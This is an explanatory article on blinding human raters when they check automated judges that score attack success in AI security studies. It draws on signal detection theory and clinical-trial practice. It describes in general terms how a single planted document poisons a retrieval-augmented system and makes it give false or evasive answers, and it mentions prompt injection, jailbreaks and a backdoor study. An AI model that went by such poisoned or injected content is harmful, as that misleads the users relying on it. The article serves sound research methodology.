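# Blinding human raters to attack status in AI safety studies

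## Human ratings in studies of adversarial content

In AI security research, blinding raters to attack status means asking people to judge an AI system's outputs without telling them which ones came from an attack. Researchers do this in studies of adversarial content, which is text written or altered to make an AI system misbehave. Examples include poisoned documents, which put false or confusing claims among the sources a system consults; prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the system processes; and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety rules.

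Studies of adversarial attacks tend to report the share of attacks that worked as their main result. Software usually produces this figure, and a few people check the software on a sample of cases. Confidence in the figure therefore depends a good deal on a small set of human judgements, and so on what the raters know when they make them.

### The path of one question

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for each question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that plant one false document per question, describes the two steps. A retriever converts the question and every document into vectors (lists of numbers) and selects the k documents closest to the question, with k often set at five. The language model then answers the question using those k documents. An attacker who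 can add a document to the collection therefore needs no access to the model. The document only has to rank among the k closest and then influence the answer.

In an invented example, the archive of a town called Ellerby runs a RAG assistant over its digitised papers, and a user asks what year the Ellerby tram depot closed. The assistant replies that accounts differ, that some records suggest the late 1950s and others a later date, and that the user should consult several sources. The reply is fluent and on topic but does not answer the question.

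The wording of that reply does not show why the model hedged. Someone may have planted a document in the archive claiming that the depot's records contradict one another. Or the archive may hold only a memoir and a couple of newspaper cuttings, none of which gives the year.

In a study, researchers put a question to the system with or without an adversarial document in its collection and record the output. Each record is an item, and its attack status is whether it came from an attacked run or a clean one. Because the researchers set up the runs, they can find an item's status in their logs without reading the answer.

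The attack outcome is whether the attack achieved its goal in that item. A person or program has to judge this from the answer, and how hard that is depends on the goal. If the attacker wants the assistant to state that the depot closed in 1931, a text search is nearly enough. *GuardRAG* (2026), which tests a defence against poisoned documents, counts an attack as successful whenever the response contains the attacker's wrong answer as a string. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it is crude because it would also count a response that mentions 1931 in order to reject it. It doesn't work for the evasive depot answer, where the attacker's goal is vagueness and there is no particular string to search for.

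For cases that need some reading, researchers use an automated judge: a language model or classifier that scores outputs in place of people. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), another study of single-document poisoning, relies on one for all its results. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the attacker's answer and the system's response, and returns a yes or a no. Refusals count as failures of the attack, as do responses that do not endorse the attacker's answer. The verdicts then add up to the attack success rate:

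attack success rate = attacked items that the judge scores as successes ÷ all attacked items

In the last step, researchers draw a set of items, often at random, and have human raters label them by the same definition of success that the judge applied. The items scored by both the raters and the judge form the validation sample. Its size varies widely. The check in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* covers 150 judgements. Lu and colleagues had three researchers label 300 answers each and found that the judge differed from their majority vote on 15. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against web-browsing agents, has human labels for 1,584 attacked runs, half of its main evaluation set.

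The rating pool is the full set of items the raters see, whether attacked or clean. It is often the same as the validation sample. The two differ when raters label items that have no verdict from the judge, or when researchers add clean answers for comparison that the judge never scored. A pool can also contain only attacked items, as in *Who Pays the Price?*

### Attack status and attack outcome

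Attack status is separate from outcome, because an attack can fail at several points. The retriever may not return the adversarial document, so the model never receives it and the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. Or the model may receive the document but give an answer that follows the other sources. Studies treat retrieval failures differently. *GuardRAG* includes them and computes its rate over all the questions under attack, while *Logic Hijacking of RAG* counts a success only where the retriever has fetched the document.

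Attacks often fail. Lu and colleagues gave their raters 300 answers, all from attacked runs, and the majority vote judged the attack successful in 202 and unsuccessful in 98. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *CamoDocs* that the success rate of a single attack ranged from about 9% to 78%, depending on the model, question set and defence. A rater who assumed that every attacked item was a success would have been wrong about a third of the time in Lu and colleagues' ToxicRAG sample, and about nine times in ten in the CamoDocs setting with the lowest success rate.

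Even on clean items, with no attack and no defence, the systems that Jung and colleagues tested answered only about 46% to 61% of questions correctly. If the attacker's goal was one specific falsehood, most of those errors would not be mistaken for a successful attack, because a system is unlikely to produce that falsehood by chance. Errors are easier to mistake for a successful attack when the goal is an unhelpful answer, because a RAG system also gives unhelpful answers when its documents don't contain the answer.

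One failed attack in *ToxicRAG* shows how judging an attack's success depends on the attacker's goal. The question was about seasonal variation on Uranus, and the attacker wanted the system to adopt a made-up claim that the planet's axis periodically reverses. The system answered "I don't know" both before and after the poisoning, so the attack failed by the study's definition. If the attacker had wanted the system to say nothing useful, the same answer would have looked like a success, even though the attack had changed nothing.

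The same answers can also give different attack success rates, depending on how researchers treat questions the system evades even without an attack. Suppose they put 100 questions like the one about the depot to a system, once clean and once attacked. The clean system evades 20, and the attacked system evades 70, including the same 20. Counting every evasive answer in the attacked runs gives a success rate of 70%. Lu and colleagues require that the clean answer did not already match the attacker's goal, and a rule of that kind would leave 50 successes out of 100, or 50%. Researchers can also drop every question on which the clean system fell short. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, their study of evasive answers, and dropped between 5 and 33 of every 100 questions. In this example, that would leave 50 successes out of 80, or 62.5%.

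A rater who sees only the evasive depot answer cannot make any of these corrections, but can judge whether the answer has the property the attacker wanted, in this case avoiding giving a year. The researchers then have to use the attack status and the clean answer to the same question to work out whether the attack caused the evasion. The rater's job can therefore be separated, at least partly, from knowledge of the status. The extent depends on the attack, since some goals make no sense to a rater who has not been told what the attacker wanted.

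### Why people still rate the answers

Software scores the items mainly because there are so many of them. The main results of Jung and colleagues cover five attack variants, seven defences, three models and three sets of 1,000 questions, or 315,000 answers. Three human ratings for each would mean nearly a million ratings. RAND, a research organisation, compared automated grading with non-expert human graders and found that in several cases a language model working from a single rubric was at least as accurate, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. In the CamoDocs study, people rated the answers to 100 questions under each of the seven defences, about 700 answers in total.

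When an automated judge scores the attacks, a study's main result depends on the judge's accuracy, and automated judges can be unreliable. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of how language models refuse harmful requests, includes a human check because a language model produced every attack-success number in the paper, "so the judge itself needs an anchor". Human labels serve as that anchor, and researchers generally treat them as the standard the judge has to meet.

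Some studies use human labels to choose an automated judge. For *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, three experts labelled 50 responses from each type of attack. The researchers compared several candidate models with the experts' majority vote and chose GPT-4o, which had the highest agreement (0.983). *The Invitation Trap* (2026), which studies a backdoor attack (a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model), calls its raters' majority vote the "human ground truth". When human raters and the judge disagree, studies tend to accept the human ratings. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the judge scored a control condition as a successful jailbreak 32.3% of the time. The human raters' figure was far lower, and the paper treats it as a correction to the judge's.

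There is reason to be more careful about that standard. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They treat the judge, whether a model or a person, as a stand-in for the true criterion of success, which researchers can rarely apply directly. A human label is therefore also a measurement, and it can be wrong in its own ways. For example, someone reading the depot answer has to decide how vague is too vague. Since the assistant mentioned the late 1950s, some readers might call the answer partial and others might call it an evasion.

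Clinical researchers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In a clinical trial, a doctor who knows which patients received the new drug and expects it to work may see improvement in a borderline case where a colleague without that knowledge would see none. Blinding withholds this information from patients, doctors or the people who assess the results, so that their expectations cannot bias what they report.

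Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates with the results of a trial that measures how many patients survive three years under each of two treatments. Recording survival takes little judgement, so an assessor's expectations have little scope to affect the record. Rating the depot answer takes more judgement, as assessing the borderline patient does. A rater who knows that someone planted a document in the archive may attribute the answer's hedging to the attacker, while one who believes the archive is clean may attribute it to thin records and let it pass. Knowing about the planted document may also help a rater notice a subtle effect that an uninformed reader would miss.

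Studies differ in whether they let raters know that an answer was attacked. The raters in *ToxicRAG* saw each answer from before and after the poisoning side by side, along with the answer the attacker wanted, so they must have known which was which. The raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* saw only a request and a response. Outside security research, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance. Its own raters did not know which model or experimental condition the work they scored came from.

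## What is hidden from raters, and who else is blinded

Calling a rater "blind" does not specify what the rater does not know. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, note that clinical trials most often hide which treatment each patient received. The nearest equivalent in a study of adversarial content is the attack status. Researchers can also hide the attack method, the model's identity, the automated judge's score and reasoning, the other raters' labels, and the hypothesis. A rater may be blind to some of these and know the rest. For example, a rater may know about the planted document in the Ellerby archive but not how the automated judge scored the answer.

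### What researchers hide, and why

Four recent studies differed in what they hid from raters. Only one is about attacks, but all four used human ratings to check an automated judge.

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that refuse harmful requests about equally often. One model in each pair had only safety training, while the other first learned from 1,000 harmful examples. The researchers translated the models' internal states into words, and a judge decided which words named something concretely harmful in the context of the user's request. Human raters then checked 700 request-word pairs.

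*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested whether language models invent facts about their users. Each model received three facts about a fictional user and wrote something personal, such as a dating profile. A judge sorted the claims about the user into four classes, from grounded in the facts to fabricated, and one human rater did the same for 400 of them.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models' test scores really depend on how the prompt is worded. Three undergraduates marked answers as right or wrong, including 12 answers to each question, one per prompt wording.

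*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to rewrite harmful requests and another to refuse them. A judge scored how fully each response met the original request, and three people rated 100 responses on a scale from 0 to 5.

| What raters do not know | Bias this is meant to prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack status | Blaming the attacker for an ambiguous answer | Closest case: Yang and colleagues hid whether a model had trained on harmful examples |
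| Attack method | Favouring the method the researchers proposed | Closest case: Hua and colleagues gave raters no column for the prompt wording |
| Model's identity | Judging an answer by the model's reputation | Sun and colleagues hid which model made each claim |
| Judge's score and reasoning | Drifting towards the judge's verdict | Sun and colleagues hid both |
| Other raters' labels | Conforming to a colleague | Yang and colleagues had a second person rate 100 pairs independently |
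| Hypothesis | Giving the labels the researchers hope for | Hua and colleagues hid the paper's topic; the raters in *CHASE* were co-authors and knew it |

In the DANGERLENS study, the equivalent of attack status is training history, which records whether someone had interfered with the model. The raters saw only the request and the word, not the model's size or history, the training run the word came from, the judge's score, or the probe's value. A rater who knew that a borderline word came from the model with harmful training might have been more likely to call it harmful. This bias would not have changed the study's comparison of the models, which uses the judge's labels. But it could have hidden cases where the judge wrongly called a word harmful, which the human check was meant to find.

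Hiding the attack method matters most when a study compares several attacks or defences, one of which is usually the researchers' own. A rater who recognises the researchers' method may give it the benefit of the doubt, even in a pool that contains only attacked items, like the one in *Who Pays the Price?*. Raters who know how the researchers assembled such a pool know that every item was attacked, but they need not know which attack produced which item. Hua and colleagues similarly directed raters to the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, in instructions that do not mention the prompt wording that the study was comparing.

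A model's name can affect a rating in much the same way. Sun and colleagues compared 12 models, some well known and others small and cheap. A rater who knew that the evasive depot answer came from a small model might attribute the hedging to limited ability and not look for another cause, but might find the same answer suspicious if it came from a leading model.

Raters do not see the judge's output because their labels are supposed to test the judge. In one case from Sun and colleagues, the known facts about a user concerned knitting, a rare parrot and piano improvisation, and the model claimed that the user sits in coffee houses. The judge called this a stereotype, apparently because it associated such hobbies with going to cafés. The human rater found no support for the claim and labelled it a fabrication. A rater who had read the judge's explanation first might well have accepted it,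 and the results would then have shown no disagreement.

Hypotheses are harder to hide, because raters can often guess what a study is about. Hua and colleagues recruited students with no prior exposure to the project and told them that their work would appear in a paper, but not what the paper was about. A rater who knew that the researchers doubted the effect of prompt wording might have marked all 12 answers to a question alike. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, a checklist for psychologists, similarly warns experimenters against recruiting participants who already know about the research, such as fellow students. Keeping a study's purpose completely secret can also conflict with the duty to warn raters. The manual for the DANGERLENS raters described the requests as AI safety research material that might distress them.

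The co-authors who rated responses for *CHASE* could not be blind to the hypothesis. They also had a stake in the result, since the judge's score was part of the reward that trained the attacking model, and a poor match with human ratings would have cast doubt on that training. They could still have rated the 100 responses without knowing the judge's scores or whether each response was a model output, an answer written by a person or a synthetic example of a successful attack. The paper's account of the rating mentions no such precaution.

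Co-authors have the advantage of knowing what the scale is supposed to measure, but these three did not agree especially closely. Their pairwise kappas, which measure agreement beyond what chance would produce, ranged from 0.47 to 0.70. They are therefore unlikely to have simply copied one another, but they could still have shared a leaning.

Hiding the hypothesis can still help when raters can recognise the attacked items. *Reporting animal research* (Percie du Sert, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2020) discusses experiments where the treated animals are visibly different, so the assessor cannot be blind to the treatment. It suggests passing the data to someone who has no interest in the outcome and does not know whether the treatment should help or harm. Similarly, an outside rater who can tell that an answer came from an attack, but not whether the researchers hope the attack succeeded, has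 less reason to favour either result.

### Random order, independent rating and allocation concealment

Descriptions of blinding often also mention random order. Sun and colleagues drew 100 claims from each of the judge's four classes. Presenting the claims class by class could have revealed the judge's labels, so the researchers shuffled them to keep the rater blinded.

Presenting answers in random order also deals with a problem that blinding cannot solve. Raters get tired, and their standards may shift over several hundred items. If all the attacked answers came last, a rater who knew nothing about attack status could still rate them differently from the clean ones. Percie du Sert and colleagues therefore list random order of examination in addition to keeping the assessor unaware of the treatment.

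Independent rating means that raters neither see nor discuss one another's labels. It prevents conformity but does not hide the attack status. Two raters who know that the depot answer came from an attacked run can both lean towards calling it a success, even if they work in separate rooms. A reader may then mistake their agreement for accuracy.

Allocation concealment applies earlier in a trial than blinding, which hides assignments after they are made. Concealment keeps the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will receive. A doctor who knew could steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Some trials keep the assignments in sealed envelopes, and researchers have reportedly opened them early or held them up to the light.

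Many attack studies put every question to the system both with and without the attack, so there is no assignment to conceal. Concealment matters when researchers attack one set of questions and leave another set clean, because someone who knew which set the next question would go into could put the easy questions in the attacked set. Choosing the validation sample carries a similar risk. A researcher who has seen the judge's verdicts might pick clear cases that any human rater would label the same way. Drawing the items at random, as Sun and colleagues did within each class, prevents this.

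### Who is the second party in "double-blind"?

People disagree about which groups the term "double-blind" covers, though readers commonly take it to mean that two groups in a trial, typically the patients and the investigators, do not know who received which treatment. Lang and Stroup (2020) collected the evidence in *Who knew?*. In a 2001 study by Devereaux and colleagues, 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups they thought were blinded in a double-blind trial, and 25 textbooks gave 9. Of 83 published trials described as double-blind, 41 did not identify any group as blinded.

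Trial authors also disagree about what "double-blind" means. Monaghan and colleagues describe a survey in which they gave 15 different working meanings, and typically believed that their own was the most common. *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* discusses two large studies of bias in trials that also defined the term differently. One counted a trial as double-blind if patients and personnel did not know the treatment. The other's definitions included blinding any two of patients, personnel and outcome assessors.

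The term "double-blind" is still in use. *Expert consensus on clinical trial design guidelines for FLASH radiotherapy* (2026) defines a double-blind trial as one in which neither participants nor evaluators know the treatment, and a triple-blind trial as one in which the statisticians don't know it either.

The term "double-blind" is also hard to apply to AI studies. Researchers blind patients partly because their expectations can change how they feel and what they report. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* argues that double-blinding is not an issue in animal experiments, because animals are not susceptible to the placebo effect. The paper treats the term's use in reports of animal studies as a reason to question how well the researchers, and the journals that published them, understand blinding.

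A planted document has no expectations either, and researchers can't hide it from the model under attack, because the attack requires the model to read it. They could give the clean runs a harmless document of similar length and style, much as a trial gives some patients a placebo. That might make the comparison fairer, but the model would still read different text in the two conditions. "Double-blind" can therefore only mean something in such a study if the second blinded party is someone or something other than the model being tested.

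The person who hands out the items is one candidate for blinding, since their role is closest to that of the investigator who treats patients in a clinical trial. Raters who work from a shared spreadsheet may hardly speak to this person, but somebody still has to train them and answer their questions. If a rater asks whether "accounts differ" counts as an evasion, a colleague who knows that the model's answer came from an attacked run may say yes more readily than one who doesn't. Researchers can avoid this by having someone without access to the attack status supervise the rating.

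The analyst can also be blinded, since they still have choices to make after the labels are in. Raters may disagree or leave items unlabelled, which the DANGERLENS manual allowed. Percie du Sert and colleagues recommend that analysts know which data belong together but not which treatment each group received. In an attack study, the analyst would see the groups labelled only as A and B. They might soon guess which was which if 70% of the answers in one group were evasive and only 20% in the other. Percie du Sert and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance how to handle missing data and outliers, which leaves the analyst less room to favour a result.

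The automated judge could also be the second party, and it is the easiest to blind because researchers can leave information out of its prompt. In the DANGERLENS study, the judge received the request, its category of harm and a single word, but not the model's identity or training history, the response the model had written, or the hypothesis. Yang and colleagues also reused a judgement whenever the same word came up for the same request, so the judge could not call that word harmful for one model and harmless for the other. This is a stronger safeguard than blinding, but it would be difficult to apply to whole answers, which rarely repeat word for word.

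A judge can also be given information that the human raters it is compared with don't have. Sun and colleagues included the fictional user's full profile in their judge's prompt but never showed it to the rater, though they describe the two as working from the same information. The prompt instructed the judge to use the profile only for a separate check of accuracy. If the judge did not follow this instruction perfectly, it may have been more lenient towards unsupported claims that happened to be true.

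"Double-blind" could also mean that two raters could not see each other's labels, or that the raters did not know two things, such as the attack status and the judge's score. Even if the term always meant that two parties were blinded, a study with raters, a supervisor, an analyst and an automated judge would have six possible pairs. Lang and Stroup count 11 groups that a clinical trial could blind, which makes 55 pairs.

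### What to report

Medical guidelines deal with this by having authors report the details. Monaghan and colleagues note that the 2010 version of CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reports of randomised trials, instructed authors to abandon "double-blind" and related terms. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has authors report who was blinded after assignment to treatments, for example participants, care providers, outcome assessors and data analysts. A second entry covers how the researchers achieved the blinding and how similar the treatments were. Allocation concealment has its own entries, so authors cannot report blinding in its place, or the reverse.

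Lang and Stroup would drop every qualifier and call a trial either blinded or unblinded. They recommend using "blind" as a verb, because a sentence such as "we blinded the outcome assessors" names who was blinded. They also propose a standard "Who Knew" table listing what information the researchers withheld from each group, how they withheld it, and whether the blinding worked. For animal studies, Percie du Sert and colleagues ask authors to report who knew the treatment at each stage, from allocation to analysis, and to give the reason if nobody was blinded.

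Readers need to know how blinding was managed as well as who was blinded. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials published in high-impact journals in 2023 and 2024. Outcome assessors were reportedly blind to the treatment in 44 of them, but 39% of the studies gave too little detail about how the researchers had managed the blinding.

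These guidelines cover medical and animal research, but AI researchers can answer the same questions briefly. Sun and colleagues nearly do this. They name the three things hidden from their rater, describe what the screen showed for each item, and explain why they shuffled the claims. Saying when the blinding ended also helps, because labels that raters revise after learning the attack status are no longer blind. A study of the Ellerby archive could cover all of this in one sentence: "Two raters from outside the team labelled the 300 answers without knowing which came from runs with a planted document, which model wrote them, how the automated judge had scored them, what the other rater had chosen or what result we expected; a colleague who did no rating removed this information, shuffled the answers and kept the key until both raters had submitted their final labels."

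## How knowing the attack status can change a rating

Hiding the attack status from raters is only worth the effort if knowing it would change their labels. Honest raters who read answers just as well either way might still label them differently if they knew the status. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence, explains why.

### Ability and criterion

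Suppose a rater reads answers from the Ellerby archive's assistant and labels each one "evasive" or "not evasive". The theory treats the rater's impression of each answer's evasiveness as a point on a line. Evasive answers tend to fall further along the line than the others, but the two groups overlap, since a good answer may contain many caveats and an evasive one may sound confident. The rater therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and labels every answer beyond it "evasive".

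The rater's ability to tell evasive answers from non-evasive ones depends on how far apart the two groups lie. In the simplest version of the theory, ratings of how evasive the answers seem to the rater form a bell curve of the same width for each group, and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the rater can only guess. If it is 2, the average evasive answer seems more evasive than about 98% of the non-evasive ones.

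Moving the criterion does not change d′. A rater with a low criterion catches nearly all the evasive answers but also mislabels many good ones, and a high criterion does the reverse. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, describe two classic ways to move a person's criterion in an experiment: changing how often the target appears, and changing the rewards and penalties for each kind of answer.

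Telling raters the attack status resembles the first method, because they will probably expect more evasive answers among the attacked items. A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should take that expectation into account. If the non-evasive answers average 0 on the line and the evasive ones average d′, the best criterion is

criterion = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the share of answers the rater expects to be evasive and ln is the natural logarithm. With a d′ of 2, a rater who expects an even split should put the criterion at 1.0. Expecting 73% of answers to be evasive lowers it to 0.5, and expecting 27% raises it to 1.5. Someone who held those two expectations about attacked and clean items would apply different standards to the same depot answer, for quite sensible reasons.

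Knowing the status might also change the impression itself, so that "accounts differ" seems more evasive. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham explain that this can't be distinguished from a change of criterion from the ratings alone, because sliding both curves half a unit up the line has the same effect as moving the cut-off half a unit down. The distinction matters for the remedy. An instruction to apply the same standard throughout might correct a criterion, but it is hard to follow if the answers actually look different.

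### What a shifted criterion does to the result

The table shows the error rates at those three criteria. The rater's ability is the same in every row, with a d′ of 2.

| What the rater knows | Criterion | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the status | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| The item was attacked | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| The item was clean | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Suppose the attack does nothing, and 10% of the answers are truly evasive in both groups. Blinded raters would label about 23% of the answers evasive, because most answers are good and the raters wrongly flag 16% of those. That is far too high, but the error is the same in both groups, so the raters correctly report no difference. Unblinded raters would label 37% of the attacked answers evasive and 13% of the clean ones, so the attack would appear to raise the rate of evasion by about 24 percentage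 points even though it had no effect.

Now suppose the attack works, and 30% of the attacked answers are evasive compared with 10% of the clean ones, a true difference of 20 percentage points. Blinded raters would report 36.3% and 22.7%, which understates the difference at about 14 points. Unblinded raters would report 49.6% and 12.9%, which overstates it at about 37 points.

Both results follow from one formula. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and t the true share of evasive answers, then on average

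reported rate = s × t + f × (1 − t) = f + (s − f) × t

When s and f are the same in both groups, subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the lone f and leaves

reported difference = (s − f) × true difference

In the example, s − f is 0.68, which turns 20 points into 14. When the error rates differ, a gap can appear from nothing. With the same t in both groups, and A and C standing for attacked and clean,

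reported difference = (s_A − s_C) × t + (f_A − f_C) × (1 − t)

Both bracketed terms equal 0.24 here because the two criteria are the same distance from the midpoint between the curves, on opposite sides. The spurious gap is therefore 24 percentage points, whatever the true rate is.

Shrinkage is the less serious problem. As long as raters do better than chance, it can't create or reverse an effect, and a researcher with a good estimate of s − f can divide the observed difference by it to recover the true one. Correcting the unblinded figures requires separate error rates for attacked and clean items. Those rates have to come from reference labels that knowledge of the status has not influenced, and for evasive answers the best available labels are usually human ones.

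Chouldechova and colleagues use the same formula to compare AI systems. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both, but the expected attack success rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 on the first system's responses, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second's. Since d′ is about 1.8 for the first and 1.7 for the second, this is close to a pure change of criterion. A validation study that reported only overall accuracy would miss such a change, whether it tested this judge or human raters.

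### The case for blinding, premise by premise

The worked example assumes a good deal about the raters and the task. Set out in full, the argument for blinding needs five premises:

1. The rating requires judgement.
2. Raters expect attacked and clean items to differ.
3. Raters know which items are which.
4. Their error rates therefore differ between the two groups.
5. Hiding the status does no greater harm.

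Some outcomes require little judgement because they can be read from a log, such as whether a web-browsing agent sent money to the attacker's account. In signal detection terms, d′ is very large for these outcomes, so a shift in the rater's criterion has almost no effect. With criteria half a unit either side of the midpoint, the spurious gap falls from 24 percentage points at a d′ of 2 to 6 points at a d′ of 4, and to less than 1 point at a d′ of 6. Studies of this kind therefore gain little from blinding. Someone still has to decide which events count, though, and that could require judgement if, for example, an agent filled in the payment form but never submitted it.

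A strict rubric is meant to achieve something similar for written answers. A rule that an answer is evasive unless it names a single year would settle the depot case, but it would also label as evasive a helpful answer that narrowed the closure to 1958 or 1959 and explained why the sources disagree. Loosening the rule to allow such answers lets the rater's expectations influence the rating again. Many attack studies are much less strict than this, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that they seldom define success clearly.

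*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* (van Wilgenburg and Elgar, 2013) lists four conditions that make observations prone to bias: a subject that is hard to perceive, an unclear definition, a need for subjective assessment, and an observer with an interest in the outcome. The depot answer is easy to read, but the other three conditions could all apply to its rater.

**Expectations.** The word "attacked" could create an expectation that biases ratings, even in a rater who has never heard of RAG and has no particular view about what an attack does. Such expectations seem easy to create. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar describe an experiment in which students watched flatworms that researchers had divided into groups at random. Students who had been told that their worms were active counted 49 turns on average, and those who expected sluggish worms counted 10. These were inexperienced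 observers, and trained ones may do better.

Expectations about clean items also affect ratings. In studies of whether ants recognise their nestmates, researchers expect no fighting between ants from the same nest. Van Wilgenburg and Elgar found that unblinded studies reported such fighting less often than blinded ones. A rater who knows that an answer is clean may likewise fail to mark a real evasion. This would lower the rate of evasions recorded for clean answers and make the attack look more effective by comparison.

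Raters may learn the attack status from the researchers or work it out from the answers. If they can work it out, blinding is less effective, but the reason for blinding still applies.

Researchers sometimes use several raters to deal with bias. Whether this works depends on how the labels are combined and where the errors come from. Averaging the rates that different raters report does not reduce a bias they share, so a thousand raters with the criteria in the table would still report a 24-point gap on average. A majority vote on each item can help if the raters err independently. With three such raters, the gap falls from 24 points to 21, and a very large panel would eliminate it because each rater is right more often than not. But raters who hesitate over the depot answer probably do so for the same reason, which is that the answer is borderline. If they all get the same impression from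 it and share the same criterion, a majority vote is no better than one person's label.

Other raters, knowing that they could be biased against attacked items, might over-correct by demanding especially strong evidence before calling one evasive. Their errors would still differ by group, but in the opposite direction. Swapping the two unblinded criteria in the example turns a true increase of 20 points into an apparent decrease of about 12. If a team had both kinds of rater, their biases might cancel out, but the team couldn't tell from the unblinded labels.

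Error rates can also differ for reasons unrelated to what the raters know. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaks that use nonsense strings may produce garbled responses, which automated judges can mistake for successes. Human raters could also find one kind of answer harder to assess than another. Blinding removes only the differences that come from knowing the attack status, so researchers should not assume that error rates are equal in a blinded study.

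Withholding the attack status can make labels worse, because the status is relevant information. Suppose 73% of attacked answers and 27% of clean ones are actually evasive, and unblinded raters expect those rates. They would mislabel about 13% of the items, compared with 16% for blinded raters. They would also report a difference of 53 points between attacked and clean answers, which is closer to the true 46 than the 31 that blinded raters would report.

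This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the raters already know roughly what the study is trying to find out. Raters with the same expectations would report the 24-point effect even for an attack that did nothing. Researchers who were confident of the rates in advance would have little reason to run the study, and such confidence is least justified for an attack that nobody has tested before.

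Knowing the attack status could also make a rater better at judging answers. For example, a rater who has read the planted document may recognise its wording in an answer. If d′ rose only for attacked items, error rates would still differ between attacked and clean items. When the benefit comes from knowing the attacker's goal, researchers can give raters that goal for every item, including the clean ones.

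### Authors who rate their own attack

Authors who rate the results of their own attack have expectations like anyone else's, and they also have something to gain. The theory handles this through the rewards and penalties that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mention. If one kind of mistake matters more to the rater than the other, the best criterion moves by

ln(cost of a false success ÷ cost of a missed success) / d′

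With a d′ of 2 and no expectation either way, an author who minded missing a success 2.7 times as much as wrongly claiming one would have a criterion of 0.5 instead of 1.0, the same shift that the unblinded rater made in the worked example. Few authors would reason this way deliberately, but Van Wilgenburg and Elgar describe confirmation bias as largely automatic and unintentional, so good faith gives little protection against it.

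If the pool mixes attacked and clean items, blinding removes most of the advantage an author gains from applying the label "evasive" generously. An author who can't see the status will label clean answers just as generously, so the two effects largely cancel when attacked and clean items are compared. If the pool contains only the author's attacked items, there is no status to hide, and generous labeling directly raises the reported attack success rate. With a true rate of 30%, the author would report 50%, while a rater with a criterion of 1.0 would report 36%.

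If the author can also recognise the attack method, rating their own attack leniently and a rival's strictly could give their own a 24-point advantage even when the two are equally effective. Authors who propose a defence have the opposite incentive, since they want few successes among the defended items.

Paying outside raters a bonus for correct labels could also help, provided that some items have indisputable answers. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a meta-analysis of 30 experiments on misinformation, found that financial incentives made people better at telling true from false without changing their criterion.

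### General warnings

Raters who don't know which items are adversarial may still know that some are. Knowing this probably lowers their criterion for labelling an answer a success, but it should do so for attacked and clean items alike. If every criterion in the earlier example fell from 1.0 to 0.5, the raters would report evasion rates of 50% and 37% instead of 36% and 23%. The difference between the groups would shrink only from about 14 points to 12. Telling raters that some items are adversarial is therefore a small problem for a study that compares attacked items with clean ones, but a larger one for a study whose main result is a single attack success rate.

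Research on false news offers some evidence on whether warnings work this way. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, recruited 2,994 people in the United States, most of whom rated the accuracy of six false headlines and three true ones on a four-point scale. Some first saw a general warning about misleading articles. The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true ones by 0.12, so people became slightly more doubtful of both and apparently no better at telling them apart.

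Other participants saw tags on particular false headlines. A "Disputed" tag lowered a headline's rating by 0.24 points and a "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34, with no measurable effect on the true headlines. Revealing an item's attack status is more like attaching a tag than giving a general warning, which suggests that it would have a larger effect than a warning. The comparison is imperfect because the tags gave people the answer to the question they were considering, while attack status doesn't reveal whether the attack succeeded.

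Warnings can also be more specific. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told 365 people that at least one of five videos they were about to watch was a deepfake, a fake video made with AI. Only 21.6% picked only the deepfake. Nearly half chose more than one video, and because there was just one deepfake, they had mistaken at least one genuine video for a fake. It is unclear how much of this suspicion came from the warning, because participants who received no warning answered a different question, about whether anything seemed out of the ordinary.

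Lewis and colleagues also give a simple model of how a viewer's prior beliefs combine with what they see. When viewers can't tell fake videos from genuine ones at all, their verdict that a video is fake adds nothing to what they believed beforehand. Similarly, labels for the most ambiguous answers in a rating pool may mostly reflect what the raters were led to expect.

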